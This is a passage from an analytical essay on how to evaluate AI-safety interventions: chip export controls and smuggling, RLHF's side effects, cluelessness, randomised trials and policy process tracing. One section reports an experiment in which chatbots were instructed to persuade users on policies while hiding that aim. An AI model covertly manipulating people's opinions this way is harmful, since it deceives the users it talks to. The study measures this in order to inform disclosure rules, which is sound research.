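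This estimate is close to ChinaTalk's, but the two are not independent because both draw on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap covers one route and doesn't show what was shipped, but it makes very low estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

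Epoch AI describes its estimate as about a third of China's computing power, twice the share in ChinaTalk's table. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI's total for China leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Putting Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 into ChinaTalk's total would give a share of 22 per cent.

A Chinese developer can legally rent the use of a chip that never enters China. *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes an investor who describes chips in the Malaysian region of Johor complying fully with US rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 the US began to require licences for foreign data centres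 that supply Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold, and for chip exports to several Southeast Asian countries.

*Domestic chips.* Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that Huawei's output will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, even under generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can produce. Separate US controls on chip-making equipment hold Huawei back, which limits China's ability to offset the chip export controls with domestic chips.

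*More efficient training.* In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes model designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that need much less computing power and memory. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the controls' effect such designs cancel, but two figures suggest a limit. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on research by the Institute for Progress, says the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, but the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind.

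If leading developers multiplied their training compute by four each year, a 16-fold advantage in compute would equal a two-year lead. A lag of 6.5 months would then mean that something had closed almost three quarters of the gap. One possible cause is efficiency, and another, which the Institute for Progress emphasises, is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The calculation is rough, because national totals are a poor guide to the size of any single training run. It also doesn't show that the controls caused the efficient designs, since every developer wants to save money on chips and American companies can copy a published method.

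### From chips denied to a net effect

These estimates describe what China has, but the effect of the controls also depends on what it would have had without them. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought or rented 5 million H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers. They legally bought 0.46 million, so the controls appear to have denied them 4.54 million. Smuggling and renting supplied 1.48 million, which reduces the effect to 3.06 million. If the controls also caused the production of all 0.90 million Chinese-made equivalents, the effect falls to 2.16 million. In this example, the responses cancel 33 per cent of the apparent benefit if the controls caused none of the Chinese production, and 52 per cent if they caused all of it.

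This result depends heavily on the assumption of 5 million. If Chinese companies would have got only 2.5 million from abroad, the same estimates imply anything from a reduction of 0.56 million to an increase of 0.34 million. The increase is unlikely, because China would have made some chips anyway, but more precise data on smuggling would not rule it out.

Reports from the companies suggest that the controls do have some effect. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that DeepSeek restricted use of its chatbot so that it had more computing power for training, and that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing a popular model. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research. American cloud companies are short of chips too, so a shortage alone is weak evidence that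 the controls have an effect. The engineers' accounts are better evidence because they describe how the shortages affected research.

### Why analysts disagree about the same figures

Some of the disagreement is about how China would have behaved without the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should stay reliant on American technology, and that restrictions strengthen Chinese chip makers. Supporters of the controls reply that Xi Jinping had already made domestic chips a matter of national security. Huawei's announcement that its next AI chip would be ready three quarters early fits both accounts. It came before the November 2026 restrictions, so it can't be a response to them, but it could be a response to earlier ones.

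People also weigh the near and distant future differently. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* describes new rules that disrupt Chinese AI now but may speed up China's move to its own chips. Suppose the rules reduce risk by two units a year from 2027 to 2030, then raise it by one unit a year because China's chip industry is stronger. They would reduce total risk by eight units if the dangerous period ends in 2030, but increase it by seven if the period lasts until 2045. Two analysts who agree on all the chip figures could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about when AI will be most dangerous.

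*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chip policy comes too late if powerful AI is close, and that if powerful AI is far away, a country's success will depend more on how well it uses AI than on who controls chip production. After a discussion with Grunewald, the author added that export controls probably would matter.

A deeper disagreement is about the last step, whether an American lead would lower risk. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a country with a big lead might find it easier to negotiate a slowdown, because in a close race a country that broke the deal could win. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that if the US used its lead to try to crush China, a preemptive war would become more likely.

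Chips that China doesn't get go to other buyers. An analyst quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily expects North American cloud companies to absorb much of the supply. This is no problem if the main danger is Chinese military AI. But if the main danger is that any leading developer could lose control of its systems, redirecting chips from China to North America mostly moves the risk instead of reducing it.

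### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that may have sped up AI development. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, introduced an influential version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will like. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

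In 2022 OpenAI applied this method to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method. Critics argue that this work by safety researchers helped turn an awkward research tool into a mass product, which brought in investment and intensified the race between companies.

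Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well for products at the time, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought the work was a necessary basis for research on harder safety problems. Christiano helped develop the method, so he has a personal stake in the answer, but his claim about imitation is testable.

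In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred models trained with human feedback to models of the same size trained only to imitate good answers. The experiments did not establish whether a chatbot trained only by imitation would have been good enough to attract a hundred million users. Researchers could investigate this by giving large groups of users one version or the other and comparing how many return after a month. They could also check internal plans from 2020 to 2022 to see whether product teams with no connection to safety research were already working on similar methods. If so, the safety researchers probably brought commercial chatbots forward by months at most.

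If 1,000 people work on AI safety and RLHF brought dangerous systems forward by even three months, the field lost 250 researcher-years of preparation. To make up for this, RLHF would have to improve the remaining research by at least that much. The loss is smaller if a year of work becomes more productive once researchers have better models to study, which it may.

The same effect can occur when people change jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI before they started a company that builds frontier models. Karnofsky defends Anthropic on the grounds that it can make safety measures cheap and practical, encourage competitors to adopt them, and inform the world about how powerful models behave. But it also adds another strong competitor to the race. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. Epoch AI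 studies trends in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy.

A training programme should check whether any of its alumni do work that offsets its benefit. Suppose it adds 20 safety researchers to the field, and four other alumni join teams that make frontier models more capable. The programme does net harm if each of the four does more than five times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. But an alumnus on one of these teams adds little harm if the company would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

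### The argument from unknown sign

Some people draw a much more general conclusion from cases like these:

1. The indirect effects of an intervention may be larger than its intended effect.
2. Nobody knows whether the indirect effects are good or bad on balance.
3. Therefore, nobody can call the expected benefit of the intervention positive.

The first premise is plausible for work on unlikely outcomes. If a project would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, even a slight effect on the speed of AI development could outweigh that benefit. The second premise is a problem because "nobody knows" could mean two things.

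In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about consequences. Helping someone across a road may delay drivers and so change which children they later conceive, with enormous consequences. But we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant from helping than from not helping, so these possibilities cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, there are specific reasons to expect both better and worse consequences, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Export controls seem to be an example of the second kind, since they may delay a rival's AI while strengthening its chip industry.

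Suppose an intervention has an intended benefit of 1 and an indirect effect of 5, which is good with probability p and bad otherwise:

expected benefit = 1 + 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 4

If ignorance means that p is 0.5, the indirect effects cancel and the expected benefit is 1, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But if the evidence supports any value of p between 0.35 and 0.6, the expected benefit could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2. The argument therefore depends on both complex cluelessness and a range of reasonable probabilities that extends below 0.4.

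Jesse Clifton accepted a version of this argument and changed jobs because of it. He was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of such work, measured by expected total suffering. The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the board and remaining staff had not. His successors took the arguments seriously but still thought the work should continue.

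Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether a well-chosen project could be at least 60 per cent likely to be positive, with the other 40 per cent covering neutral as well as harmful results, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49. Karnofsky said he thought they were "worse than 51/49" and that further reflection would bring the chance of doing good close to 50 per cent. He was talking about effects on the whole long-run future, and he agreed that 60/40 was more reasonable for a narrower aim. He did not say that his work had a 49 per cent chance of making things worse, although people sometimes report that he did.

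When a project is about as likely to do good as harm, its expected benefit still depends on how large each would be. A project with a 51 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing 2 units of harm has an expected benefit of about 4 units. If the good is 2 units and the harm is 10, the expected loss is about 4 units.

Ignorance is rarely symmetric, because some evidence usually favours one side. This answers the argument only when the evidence keeps p above the break-even point, and the evidence could instead favour the harmful side. Greaves uses the same lack of symmetry to explain why good and bad effects don't simply cancel. In the example, an evaluator would need to show only that the indirect effects have more than a 40 per cent chance of being good, not that they are probably good.

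Another reply is to choose actions that are good in most scenarios. Karnofsky suggests protecting models against sabotage. Unlike protection against theft, this helps even if only three of ten companies do it, because the world then has three models it can trust. But Wiblin points out that fear of sabotage might discourage countries from racing, so even this protection could do harm. Counting scenarios also isn't enough, because an action that does 1 unit of good in nine equally likely scenarios and 20 units of harm in the tenth is harmful on average.

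Declining to act also has unknown effects, since a donor who keeps her money or gives it to another cause changes the future too. This weakens the argument for doing nothing when we don't know whether a project does more good than harm, but it doesn't make the project look any better. Clifton moved partly into animal welfare grantmaking and acknowledged that cluelessness might undermine that work as well. Karnofsky makes a similar point about bed nets, whose effects on all future generations are very hard to predict.

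Taken to its limit, the argument applies to almost every choice, so it gives little help in choosing between them. It is stronger against confident claims about the next billion years than against a claim that an intervention will lower the chance of weight theft by 2030. Most evaluations concern narrower claims like the second, and evidence can change their conclusions.

### Measuring the harmful response

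Evaluators should name the most likely harmful response before the intervention starts, while they can still collect data on it. Otherwise supporters can dismiss every bad result as unrelated, and critics can blame the intervention for anything that goes wrong.

| Intervention | Likeliest harmful response | What to measure beside the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-security scorecard | Thieves move to weaker companies | Attempted thefts at all ten companies, including those that did not improve |
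| Training programme | Alumni make frontier models more capable | Which team each alumnus works on, and whom the company would otherwise have hired |
| Briefings for legislators | Opponents organise | Industry spending and meetings on the same bill, before and after the campaign becomes visible |
| A new safety technique | Developers release more capable models sooner or drop other safeguards | Release dates and safeguards at developers that adopt it and at those that don't |

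Industry lobbying may grow even without a campaign, so an evaluator should compare industry's lobbying spending on bills that campaigners publicly supported with its spending on similar bills that they did not campaign on.

An evaluator may be able to bound a response that is hard to measure. For example, the new US restrictions on renting chips abroad could remove at most the roughly 1.03 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. To replace them all, Huawei would have to make about 1.3 million extra Ascend 910C chips, at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. It planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Even if that chip is somewhat more powerful, Huawei is unlikely to cancel the restrictions' full effect within a year. Smuggling could cancel more of it, so the evaluator would need to track both smuggling and Huawei's production.

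This bound doesn't cover the possibility that the restrictions give China a much stronger chip industry by 2035. The evaluator could write down in advance what would count as a warning of that. The Council on Foreign Relations projects that Huawei's output will be about 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027. If it passed 10 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, substitution would be much stronger than supporters of the controls expect, and they should lower their estimate of the controls' long-term benefit.

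## Experiments on single links of the chain

Nobody can run a controlled trial of export controls on chips, because the world has only one chip industry and the catastrophe that supporters of the controls fear has never happened. But many single links in a chain occur often enough for a trial. Thousands of mayors could act on the same piece of research, auditors visit hundreds of similar factories, and millions of people talk to chatbots.

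A randomised trial assigns the intervention at random, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the intervention is probably the cause. The result can replace a guess about one step in a causal path, though we would still be guessing about the other steps.

### From evidence to a decision

Groups that brief legislators or publish research assume that people in power will act on what they learn. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Brazilian mayors. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people were due to attend a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been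 invited phoned town officials and asked whether the town sent reminders.

In the control group, 32 per cent of towns adopted the policy. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, but only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended. Because those who attended were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, then divided the difference in adoption by the share of mayors whom the invitation brought in. Each invitation therefore raised the chance of adoption by about 3.9 points (10.3 × 0.379), or roughly 34 extra towns among the 881 invited. A campaign group that plans its budget by the number of legislators it contacts should use the 3.9-point figure.

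The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. It also relies on what officials said over the phone. But finance staff had less reason than the mayors to please the organisers, and their answers implied the same effect. The session also had no effect on an unrelated policy that the interviewers asked about.

It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same trusted organisation might have worked equally well. Reminder letters are also cheap, uncontroversial and bring in money, so a mayor has little reason to refuse them, whereas an AI company may have to delay a product to adopt a safety measure.

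Even people who know what works often don't do it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply psychology to their letters and emails. In one trial, a city compared its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one. City staff had helped design the new versions, dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and seen the results. Yet the cities kept using the new version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent).

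| Type of trial | Share in which the city adopted the new version |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse than the comparison | 25% |
| It did better, but the difference could easily be luck | 25% |
| It did better, and the difference was statistically significant | 30% |
| The city already sent a letter or email of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The city first sent one for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

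Cities were hardly more likely to adopt a version that had worked than one that had backfired. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher when the letter already existed before the trial, whereas researchers and behavioural specialists had forecast a difference of 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. Cities already have staff and a routine for sending an existing letter, so changing the wording takes little work. They have neither for a new letter, and most went back to sending nothing after the trial. As a result, the cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have got by adopting every version that worked.

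The trials randomised who received which letter, but not whether a city already had one, so the 55-point gap is a correlation. Departments with an established letter might have been better organised in general. The gap was just as large when comparing trials within the same city, which is evidence against some versions of that explanation.

If AI companies behave like these cities, researchers will get more methods adopted by improving tests that developers already run before each release than by proposing new tests, even if the evidence for the new tests is better. Anyone who searches developers' technical reports for adopted safety methods could check this by sorting the methods into those that changed an existing step and those that added a new one.

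### From an audit to conduct

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who therefore had a reason to report what the factory wanted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

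- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks more closely earned more.

Re-checks at the ordinary plants showed that auditors under the old system often filed false readings. Auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust, with most readings just below it, but the re-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The usual price of an audit was less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them.

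The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked at both reformed and ordinary plants in the same year and reported more honestly at the reformed ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones. A few extremely dirty ordinary plants account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

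An evaluator who relied on audit reports would have concluded that the reform increased pollution, because auditors reported 83 per cent of readings at ordinary plants as compliant but only about 68 per cent at plants under the reform. Even an evaluator with accurate readings could have missed the benefit by counting compliant plants. True compliance rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, because the reductions came mostly from plants so far above the limit that they remained above it. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants.

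The trial tested the four parts together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The readings auditors reported at reformed plants rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But even with the bonus, auditors might still have lied if the factories could have dismissed them for reporting honestly.

Outside audits of AI companies have the same conflict of interest whenever the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee or decides what the auditor can see. They lack several things that made the Gujarat reform work:

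- *An agreed measurement.* The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams could measure it with the same equipment. Two teams testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon could honestly disagree, which makes it hard to pay for accuracy.
- *Interchangeable auditors.* More than 30 audit firms worked at the plants each year. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a developer has good reasons to care which of them sees its secrets.
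- *Penalties that companies expect.* In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. More honest reports gave factories a reason to clean up because the regulator might act on them.

Regulators could still copy parts of the reform. A central fund could pay auditors of AI companies, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their checks. This would work best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether an employee can copy a model's weights without approval. Without penalties, however, the audit reports would probably become more accurate without companies changing their conduct.

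### From a rule to its effect

In August 2026 an EU rule took effect that requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. One purpose of such rules is to protect people from manipulation. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how well a label provides that protection. They recruited 1,500 UK adults, asked each for their opinion on one of 60 policies, and had them talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the policy and hide its aim. The participants then gave their opinion again on a scale from 0 to 100.

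| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made almost no difference. After adjusting for the policy and for earlier opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, so they had not overlooked it. It probably made little difference because 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to change their minds gave them new information, and it cut the shift in opinion roughly in half.

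Compliance with the identity rule would therefore be a poor measure of protection from persuasion. Suppose every campaign starts with an unlabelled chatbot and then adds the label. Compliance rises from zero to 100 per cent, but the average shift in opinion stays at about 13 points. If half the campaigns also disclosed their intent, the average would fall to just under 10 points. A regulator who reported compliance rates of 100 and 50 per cent would make the identity rule look twice as successful as the intent rule, although only the intent rule reduced the shift in opinion.

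Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is evidence about people who knowingly talk to a chatbot about politics. The identity rule may have a larger effect where people do not already know they are dealing with a machine, for example on a dating site or in a series of emails. It may also have benefits other than resistance to persuasion.

Their estimate for the intent disclosure probably overstates what a law would achieve. The participants saw disclosures that quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a campaign that wants to mislead people can describe its purpose as "providing information". People may also stop noticing the warning after seeing it many times. The researchers chose policies on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade, so the shifts would probably be smaller on an average policy. However, the experiment could also understate the disclosure's effect, because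 participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas people outside an experiment could read the warning and leave at once.

### From access to a model to a dangerous capability

Many interventions try to keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. They reduce risk only if access to a model makes those people more capable. A *human uplift study* tests this by giving some people access to an AI system and comparing their performance on a task with that of people without access.

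Hong and colleagues reported such a trial in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out tasks in a biology laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main task, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

This is some evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent biologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean roughly four successes in one and five in the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so the models could have nearly doubled the rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

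Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees suggested getting more information from small samples by measuring progress on each part of a task as well as completion, but they also described problems that a larger sample would not solve:

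- *The model changes during the study.* One researcher noticed that what was nominally the same model had started to refuse more requests. Participants in the first and third months of such a study may receive different help.
- *The control group cheats.* It is much easier to open a chatbot in secret than to get hold of an experimental drug. Cheating makes the groups more alike and hides any effect of the model.
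- *The participants are stand-ins.* Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and may give up sooner.
- *The task covers one route.* If a model doesn't help with one way of making a pathogen, it may still help with another.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Developers could let researchers use a frozen version of a model for the whole study. Researchers could also let people in the control group admit at the end that they used AI, without losing their payment, and then account for that use in the analysis.

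The results also go out of date quickly. By October 2026 the models in the biology trial were more than a year old, and developers had released much more capable ones. A researcher can rerun a set of test questions on a new model in an afternoon, but a new uplift study needs new participants and months of laboratory time. People also get better at using AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies measure how much a model helps people now, whereas a developer deciding on a release needs to know how much it will help people once they have had a few years of practice.

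Positive results stay informative for longer than negative ones. If a 2025 model had clearly helped novices, a 2026 model without stronger safeguards would probably help them at least as much. The failure to find an effect in 2025 gives much less reassurance about 2026 models. A developer that wants to use these trials as evidence of safety therefore has to keep repeating them, while one good trial with a positive result could justify safeguards for years.

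### Trials with a dozen companies

Trials are much harder to run on the companies that train the most capable AI models, because there are only about a dozen of them, while mayors, factories and survey participants are numerous. Suppose a non-profit sends private security advice to six of twelve companies, chosen at random, and five of the six then improve, compared with two of the other six. That is a large difference, but if the advice had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in favour of the advised companies about 12 per cent of the time.

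The companies also watch each other, hire each other's staff and compete for the same customers. *Interference* occurs when treating one participant in a trial changes the outcome for another. It can bias the comparison in either direction, as two invented trials show:

| | Companies with the intervention | Companies without it | Difference the trial would report | Average change across all companies |
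|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy better security | 20 points better | 10 points better | 10 points | 15 points |
| Rivals exploit a delayed release | 3 months later | 1 month earlier | 4 months | 1 month |

In the first trial, the evaluator would underestimate the benefit because the control group shared it. In the second, the evaluator would report a four-month delay, although releases came only one month later on average. There may have been a little interference in Gujarat too. Towards the end, auditors who had recently faced a re-check became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen there.

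Researchers usually deal with interference by randomising whole groups that have little contact, such as villages. AI companies cannot be separated this way because they all belong to one industry. Randomising within each company is more promising. For example, the Future of Life Institute could list 40 feasible changes for each of the nine companies in its Index and pick half at random to recommend publicly. This would give 180 recommended changes and 180 others. If companies made 30 per cent of the recommended changes and 15 per cent of the others, the difference would be much too large to explain by chance, even after a generous allowance for similar behaviour within each company.

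This design would measure whether a recommendation gets companies to make a particular change, but not whether they become safer overall, because a company might make the recommended changes by taking staff away from unrecommended ones. To detect this, an evaluator could check whether companies made fewer of the unrecommended changes than in earlier years.

A campaign group could also randomise when it contacts legislators. ControlAI, for example, could list the MPs it has not yet approached and contact a random half of them six months before the rest. It would lose little, since its staff can't meet everyone at once. But there are only 650 MPs, and supporters introduce their colleagues to the campaign, so some of the effect would spread to the MPs due to be contacted later. The group could measure some of that spread by asking MPs in both halves who first told them about the issue.

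### Whether the results carry over

An effect may fade or change when an organisation expands the intervention. Hjort and colleagues checked on the towns more than a year later, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions straight after the chat. A mayor may act on one session about tax letters, but probably can't act on fifty good ideas from fifty sessions. The Gujarat trial may have understated the effect of a permanent reform, because auditors knew the trial would last only two years and so had less to lose from being excluded than under a permanent system.

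The size of an effect on mayors or factories is a poor guide to its size at AI companies, but the reasons for the effect may still be useful. The tax letters served the mayors' own interests, and the honest audits mattered to factories that feared penalties. Evaluators applying either result to AI should check whether the same reason applies. For example, the Brazilian result is encouraging for a safety method that saves a developer money, but the 10-point estimate is almost irrelevant to one that delays the developer by six months in a close race.

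### Comparing trends when nobody randomised

Laws and company policies often reach some people before others, which creates a comparison without a trial. In *staggered adoption*, different units start an intervention at different times. *Difference-in-differences* compares how much the outcome changed among those who had the intervention with how much it changed among those who did not:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

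Suppose a law requires five large AI developers to undergo security audits but exempts five smaller ones. The large developers' average score rises from 40 to 60, and the smaller developers' from 35 to 50. The estimated effect of the law is 20 − 15 = 5 points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison of the large developers would give 20.

The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the law, both groups would have improved by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, but trends in earlier years are a useful check. If the large developers had already been improving by 5 points more than the small ones each year, the law probably achieved nothing. In Los Angeles, the salmonella outbreak before restaurant grading violated this assumption.

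The method also requires that the law doesn't affect the exempt companies, and that nobody reacts before it takes effect. AI developers could easily violate both conditions. Small developers may copy the large ones, and large developers may improve their security a year early because they expect the law. Either would make the estimated effect too small.

Staggered adoption also requires that companies not adopt the intervention just when they were about to improve anyway. Early adopters can also be a misleading comparison group for later ones. Suppose a policy improves security by 10 points in each year after a company adopts it, and one group adopts it at the start of 2024 and another at the start of 2026. During 2026 both groups improve by 10 points, so comparing them suggests that the policy has no effect. The evaluator should compare each group only with companies that have not yet adopted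 the policy, but with a dozen companies there may soon be none left.

The UK Government recommends staggering the roll-out of its own AI tools so that evaluators can use difference-in-differences. But no well-known study seems to apply either method to the safety practices of frontier developers. Both methods are hard to use there, partly because there are few such companies and they usually apply a policy to the whole company at once.

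AI companies' products offer better opportunities for experiments. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release new systems in phases anyway, so letting academics study the differences would be little burden. If a developer introduces a new safeguard in one country in March and another in June because of server capacity, researchers could compare reports of misuse in the two countries between March and June. But if the developer starts with the country where misuse is rising fastest, the comparison could make a useful safeguard look harmful, because misuse would have risen faster there even without it.

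## Tracing influence on a single policy decision

Parliament votes on an amendment once, and nobody can observe how the same MPs would have debated the bill if they hadn't heard from a particular campaign group. An evaluator therefore has no control group and no second trend to compare. She has to look within that one case for evidence that the group's influence would have left but a coincidence would not.

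In an invented example, a bill would require AI companies to have their security audited. In March a campaign group sends the committee a brief arguing that no company should use an audit firm it has employed in the previous three years. In June an MP tables an amendment containing that rule, the committee accepts it, and the group tells its donors that it changed the bill.

### Building a contribution story

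*Contribution analysis* is a way to judge whether an activity was one of the causes of a result. The evaluator John Mayne developed it for programmes that can't have a control group. It has six steps:

1. Ask a precise question, such as whether the brief helped to put the three-year rule into the bill.
2. Write down the theory of change, along with other explanations for the result.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists for each step.
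4. Write the *contribution story*, which is the argument that the activity helped to cause the result, and find its weakest points.
5. Look for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story or give it up.

The brief mattered only if the MP or her staff read it before drafting the amendment and used something from it that they would not otherwise have used. But the committee's own adviser may have suggested the rule, or the MP may have borrowed it from financial auditing, where similar rules are common. These explanations differ on what material the drafter had in May, so the evaluator should put most of her effort into finding that out.

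Contribution analysis is risky because a plausible story of influence is easy to write. An evaluator who lists only the evidence for the group's influence will nearly always find some, because active groups send briefs widely. The method also doesn't specify how much a piece of evidence should change her mind.

### Evidence that must exist, and evidence that hardly could otherwise

Evaluators can use *process tracing* to judge whether the brief caused the amendment, in the sense that the amendment would not have contained the rule without the brief. They ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the brief caused the amendment, and how likely if it did not. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four tests. In a *hoop test*, the evidence must be present if the explanation is true, so its absence counts strongly against the explanation but its presence proves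 little. In a *smoking-gun test*, the evidence would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true, so finding it strongly supports the explanation, while failing to find it weakens the explanation much less.

The table starts from a 20 per cent chance that the brief was the cause. The probabilities are invented.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if the brief was the cause | Probability if not | New estimate if found | New estimate if absent |
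|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The MP met the group that spring | 0.6 | 0.4 | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | Her office had the brief before drafting began | 0.98 | 0.5 | 33% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | The brief's wording appears in the amendment | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% | 10% |
| Doubly decisive | The drafter's notes credit the brief for the rule | 0.95 | 0.01 | 96% | 1% |

In the smoking-gun row, the starting probability of 20 per cent is equivalent to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The wording is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely to appear if the brief was the cause, so finding it raises the odds to 0.25 × 12 = 3, or a probability of 75 per cent. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose there were 1,000 such amendments. The brief caused 200 of them, and 120 of those contain its wording. Of the 800 it did not cause, 40 also contain the wording. The brief therefore caused 120 of the 160 amendments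 that contain the wording, which is 75 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only 5 per cent of briefs like this one cause an amendment, the same wording raises the estimate to 39 per cent.

The estimate depends even more on the 0.05, which is easy to set too low. Suppose the group and the MP's drafter both copied the phrase from a published auditing standard. The wording might then appear in 30 per cent of cases where the brief had no effect. The ratio falls from 12 to 2, and the estimate rises only from 20 to 33 per cent. If the drafter was as likely to use the phrase without the brief as with it, the match is no evidence of influence. The evaluator should search older documents for the phrase before treating the match as evidence. A copied mistake, such as a reference to the wrong clause number, is much better evidence than a well-written phrase, because two people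 are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

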